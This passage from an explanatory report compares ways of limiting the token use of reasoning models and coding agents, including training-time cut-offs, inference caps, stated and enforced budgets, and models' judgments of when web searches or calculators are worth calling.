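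Liu, Dong and colleagues then combined the improved training with other length rewards, including LASER's. These rewards changed the balance between accuracy and length, but none gave a clearly better combination of the two than the simple cut-off. Much of the difference between penalties and cut-offs in earlier studies may therefore have come from how well the training worked. Training with the cut-off also took less compute, because attempts stop at the limit.

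Even with DLER's training, a cut-off can reduce accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model that started with higher accuracy used about 55 percent fewer tokens after training with a 6,000-token cut-off, but its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4 to 63.5 percent. Liu, Dong and colleagues blame the public training data, which may be too easy for such a model. They recovered the lost accuracy by applying only the largest changes from training to the original model, which kept most of the reduction in tokens.

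A tighter cut-off of 2,000 tokens for questions the model already answered reliably shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by another 10 percent but lowered its AIME score by 1.7 points. It shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 15 percent without lowering its AIME score.

### Does trained brevity last?

To change the penalty, an operator usually has to retrain the model, and on new tests the model may not keep to the length it was trained for, as happened with LACONIC.

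But models trained to answer briefly in one subject can also become briefer in others. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained several models on mathematics with a cut-off of 4,096 tokens and tried two ways of further discouraging low-confidence passages in overlong answers. On four tests that included law and science questions, one method cut a 4-billion-parameter model's output from 4,401 tokens per answer to 1,179, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. The other method cut it to 935, and accuracy rose by 1.0 point.

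On mathematics, the same model originally averaged 62.4 percent with 6,132 tokens. One trained version averaged 62.3 percent with 2,026 tokens, and the other averaged 61.0 percent with 1,886. Training for shorter answers may reduce accuracy more than these figures show, because the test limited all three versions to 8,192 tokens. The original model averaged 7,683 tokens on AIME, so the limit must have cut off many of its answers.

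Zeng and colleagues found that too much pressure to shorten answers can make a model repeat itself, so that its answers get longer and its accuracy collapses. An operator that responded by raising the penalty would make the problem worse.

### Capping a finished model

A cap applied only when a model is used cuts off its output at the limit without changing how it reasons, and a mathematics answer that stops before its conclusion is usually useless. Zeng and colleagues tested several larger models with different limits. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that they had not trained to be brief.

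| Token limit | MATH (%) | AMC (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 16.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 2K | 51.0 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| 4K | 69.2 | 25.3 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| 8K | 83.0 | 56.6 | 45.8 | 16.7 |
| 16K | 95.2 | 83.1 | 64.3 | 56.7 |
| 32K | 97.8 | 92.8 | 80.4 | 83.3 |

With a limit of 2K tokens, the model solved about half of the MATH problems and none of the AIME problems. The 4-billion-parameter model with the gentler training solved 90.2 percent of the MATH problems with an average of 1,391 tokens. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model could still use up to 8,192 tokens on a hard problem, but that flexibility is what distinguishes a penalty or a limit on average use from a cap on each answer.

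The table also shows that the value of extra tokens depends on the task. Raising the token limit from 1K to 4K adds 53 points on MATH and nothing on AIME. Raising it from 16K to 32K adds less than 3 points on MATH and almost 27 on AIME. An operator that sets one cap for both kinds of problem has to give up correct answers on AIME or allow long answers on MATH.

The results also give a rough marginal value curve. Across all the problems in the four tests, accuracy rises by about 25 points per additional thousand tokens used between the 1K and 2K limits, and by about 12, 9, 8 and 7.5 points between later pairs of limits. The curve is steep at first and nearly flat beyond 4K. In the flat part, Weitzman's rule favors a cap unless the harm curve is even flatter, which it is when the only harm is the cost of the tokens.

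If tokens cost 1 cent per thousand, raising the limit from 16K to 32K is worthwhile when a correct answer is worth more than about 13 cents. For many tasks, a correct answer would be worth far more, so a cap at 16K would need some other justification, such as crowding.

A cap can also greatly reduce accuracy while saving few tokens. When Zeng and colleagues raised the token budget of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 2,000 to 8,000, its average use rose by only about 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy rose from 54.4 to 88.0 percent. Most answers needed little of the extra allowance, but answers to harder questions needed much more.

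### Enforced and stated budgets for a coding agent

An agent can try something, see the result and try again, unlike a model that gives a mathematics answer in one piece. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested budgets on agents that repair faulty programs. On each turn, the model submits a corrected program and receives the number of hidden tests the program passes. The study covers 5,835 runs with two open models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 4 billion.

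In the main experiment, the larger model worked on 136 repair tasks, four times each, under five conditions. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Software enforced the budget in some runs, and the instructions stated it in some. One condition replaced the statement with a sentence of similar length that didn't mention a budget, to separate the effect of the budget's meaning from the effect of adding any sentence.

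| Condition | Tasks solved (%) | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5 | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5 | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Budget enforced without a statement | 53.5 | 630 | 1,179 |
| Budget enforced, with an unrelated sentence | 60.7 | 602 | 992 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9 | 609 | 1,053 |

Enforcing the budget without mentioning it reduced the success rate by 20 percentage points and the average number of tokens per solved task about twelvefold. Without the cap, the agent used about 9,460 more tokens per run and solved one more task in every five runs, so each additional solution took about 47,000 tokens.

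At 1 cent per thousand tokens, an additional solution costs 47 cents, far less than a few minutes of a developer's time. At the marginal harm in the running example, 36 cents per thousand tokens, it costs about $17. The same cap is therefore too tight for an operator concerned only with a small bill, but may be about right for one whose agent does more harm.

A looser cap might have avoided much of this tradeoff. Of the 544 runs without a budget, 136 reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens without finding a working repair, and these runs must account for most of the tokens used in that condition. Heavy use in this experiment was therefore mainly a sign of failure, as it was for the runaway ledger agent. A cap well above 1,532 tokens could have stopped the failed runs while letting more of the others finish.

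Nabi and colleagues tested looser caps only on a second, smaller set of tasks. Success averaged 63.0 percent with a cap of 924 tokens, 70.8 percent with 1,848 and 82.4 percent with 3,696. Success was still rising at the loosest cap, so these results don't show where the gains would level off.

### Telling the agent about its budget

Stating the budget without enforcing it reduced average use by only 8 percent, and the agent still used about six times the stated amount. Its success rate rose by 2.9 percentage points, but the experiment had no control that gave an agent without a limit an unrelated sentence in place of the budget, so the budget itself may not have caused the change.

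An agent that knows about an enforced cap could try its most promising repair first, and Nabi and colleagues expected announcing the cap to help. The announcement raised the success rate by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, but the unrelated sentence raised it by 7.2 points, so the agent apparently gained nothing from knowing the budget. The 2.8-point difference between the two sentences is small enough to be due to chance.

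Reporting the remaining budget on every turn didn't help either. The agent solved 58.0 percent of tasks with the countdown and 58.7 percent with a neutral message instead. It solved 54.3 percent when warned that the attempt would end if it exceeded the budget. With a tighter cap that allowed only about one attempt, agents told the budget did 4.2 percentage points worse than those given an unrelated sentence instead.

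These tests left little room for planning because the agent had enough tokens for only one or two attempts. Knowing the budget might matter more on a long task where the agent can choose between reading files, running tests and writing code. Nabi and colleagues also note that larger commercial models, which may follow instructions better, could respond differently.

The smaller model solved only 11.1 percent of tasks with no cap and none with any of the caps, and every capped run used up its budget. An operator that set the same cap for both models would still get useful work from the larger one, but would pay for runs of the smaller one that solved no tasks.

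### Can models tell when a tool call is worthwhile?

A penalty works better than a cap only if the agent's estimates of value are accurate enough, as the formula for valuation errors showed. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' estimates of the value of web searches and calculators. Six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each answered the same questions without the tool, with the tool required, and with a free choice. The difference between a model's first two scores on a question estimates the tool's value for that question.

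In one task, the models described people, places and other subjects from real conversations, and a language model judged the accuracy of the descriptions. The table compares the models' own decisions about when to search the web with two alternatives. The first is to search for the same share of questions, chosen at random, which gives an expected gain equal to that share of the gain from always searching. The second is the best possible choice, which is to search only where this improves the score, though no model could know in advance where that would be.

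| Model | Questions searched (%) | Gain from the model's choices (points) | Gain from as many random searches (points) | Gain from the best choices (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 11 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56 | 10 | 6.2 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 20 | 18.4 | 25 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 0 | 0.3 | 9 |

GPT-OSS-120B chose its searches much better than chance. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from its searches on this task, although the right searches would have raised its score from 85 to 94 points. It was already accurate without searching, so it had fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to introduce new ones. The scores are rounded, and repeated runs of GPT-5.5 can differ, so the comparison with random searches is approximate.

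An unnecessary search can also make an answer worse. When GPT-OSS-120B already gave a highly accurate description without searching, requiring it to search reduced its accuracy about a third of the time. In one case, a model asked about "sky blue" correctly described the color without a search, but described an English football club after searching.

The calculator results show a different kind of misjudgment. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 99 percent of a set of multiplication problems by itself but used the calculator on 66 percent of them. The calculator was free and correct, so the unnecessary calls did not lower the model's score. If each call had a price, they would waste money, and an operator would need the model to respond to that price.

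### Prices stated in a prompt

Wu and colleagues tested this by telling open models the cost of each search and a total budget of $10,000. At $50 per search, the budget covered 200 of the 500 questions. Most models searched less as the cost rose, as they must for a penalty to work, but they generally still exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within it, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama and Mistral barely responded to the cost, and Gemma often overspent even at more than $50 per search. No model controlled its use when the prompt left the budget implicit.

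The models also chose poorly which searches to make. Wu and colleagues counted only the searches that fit within the budget, in the order the models made them, and compared them with the most valuable ones. Some models picked the single best search when the budget was very tight, but their choices got worse as the budget grew. Most models gained slightly more from their searches when the prompt didn't mention costs, and the difference was larger for Llama and Mistral.

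These stated prices are weaker than the penalties in Weitzman's model because the language models paid nothing and had not been trained to value saving money. The experiment therefore shows that writing a price into the instructions is an unreliable substitute for a penalty in the objective, but it doesn't show how a language model would behave after training with that penalty.

Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether a model could answer each question well without help. For most of the open models, the classifier was more accurate than the model's own judgment. When the budget allowed help on 40 percent of the questions, using the classifier to choose which ones raised one 30-billion-parameter model's score from 74 to 78 points.

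The classifier did not always improve scores. When GPT-OSS-120B could search on only 20 percent of the questions, it scored 68 points by choosing them itself and 66 when the classifier chose. Predicting how much a search would help was harder than predicting whether the model needed help, because the benefit depends on what the search returns. An operator could still use such a classifier to assign a fixed number of searches, much as CLEAR assigns tokens, and have software enforce the total.
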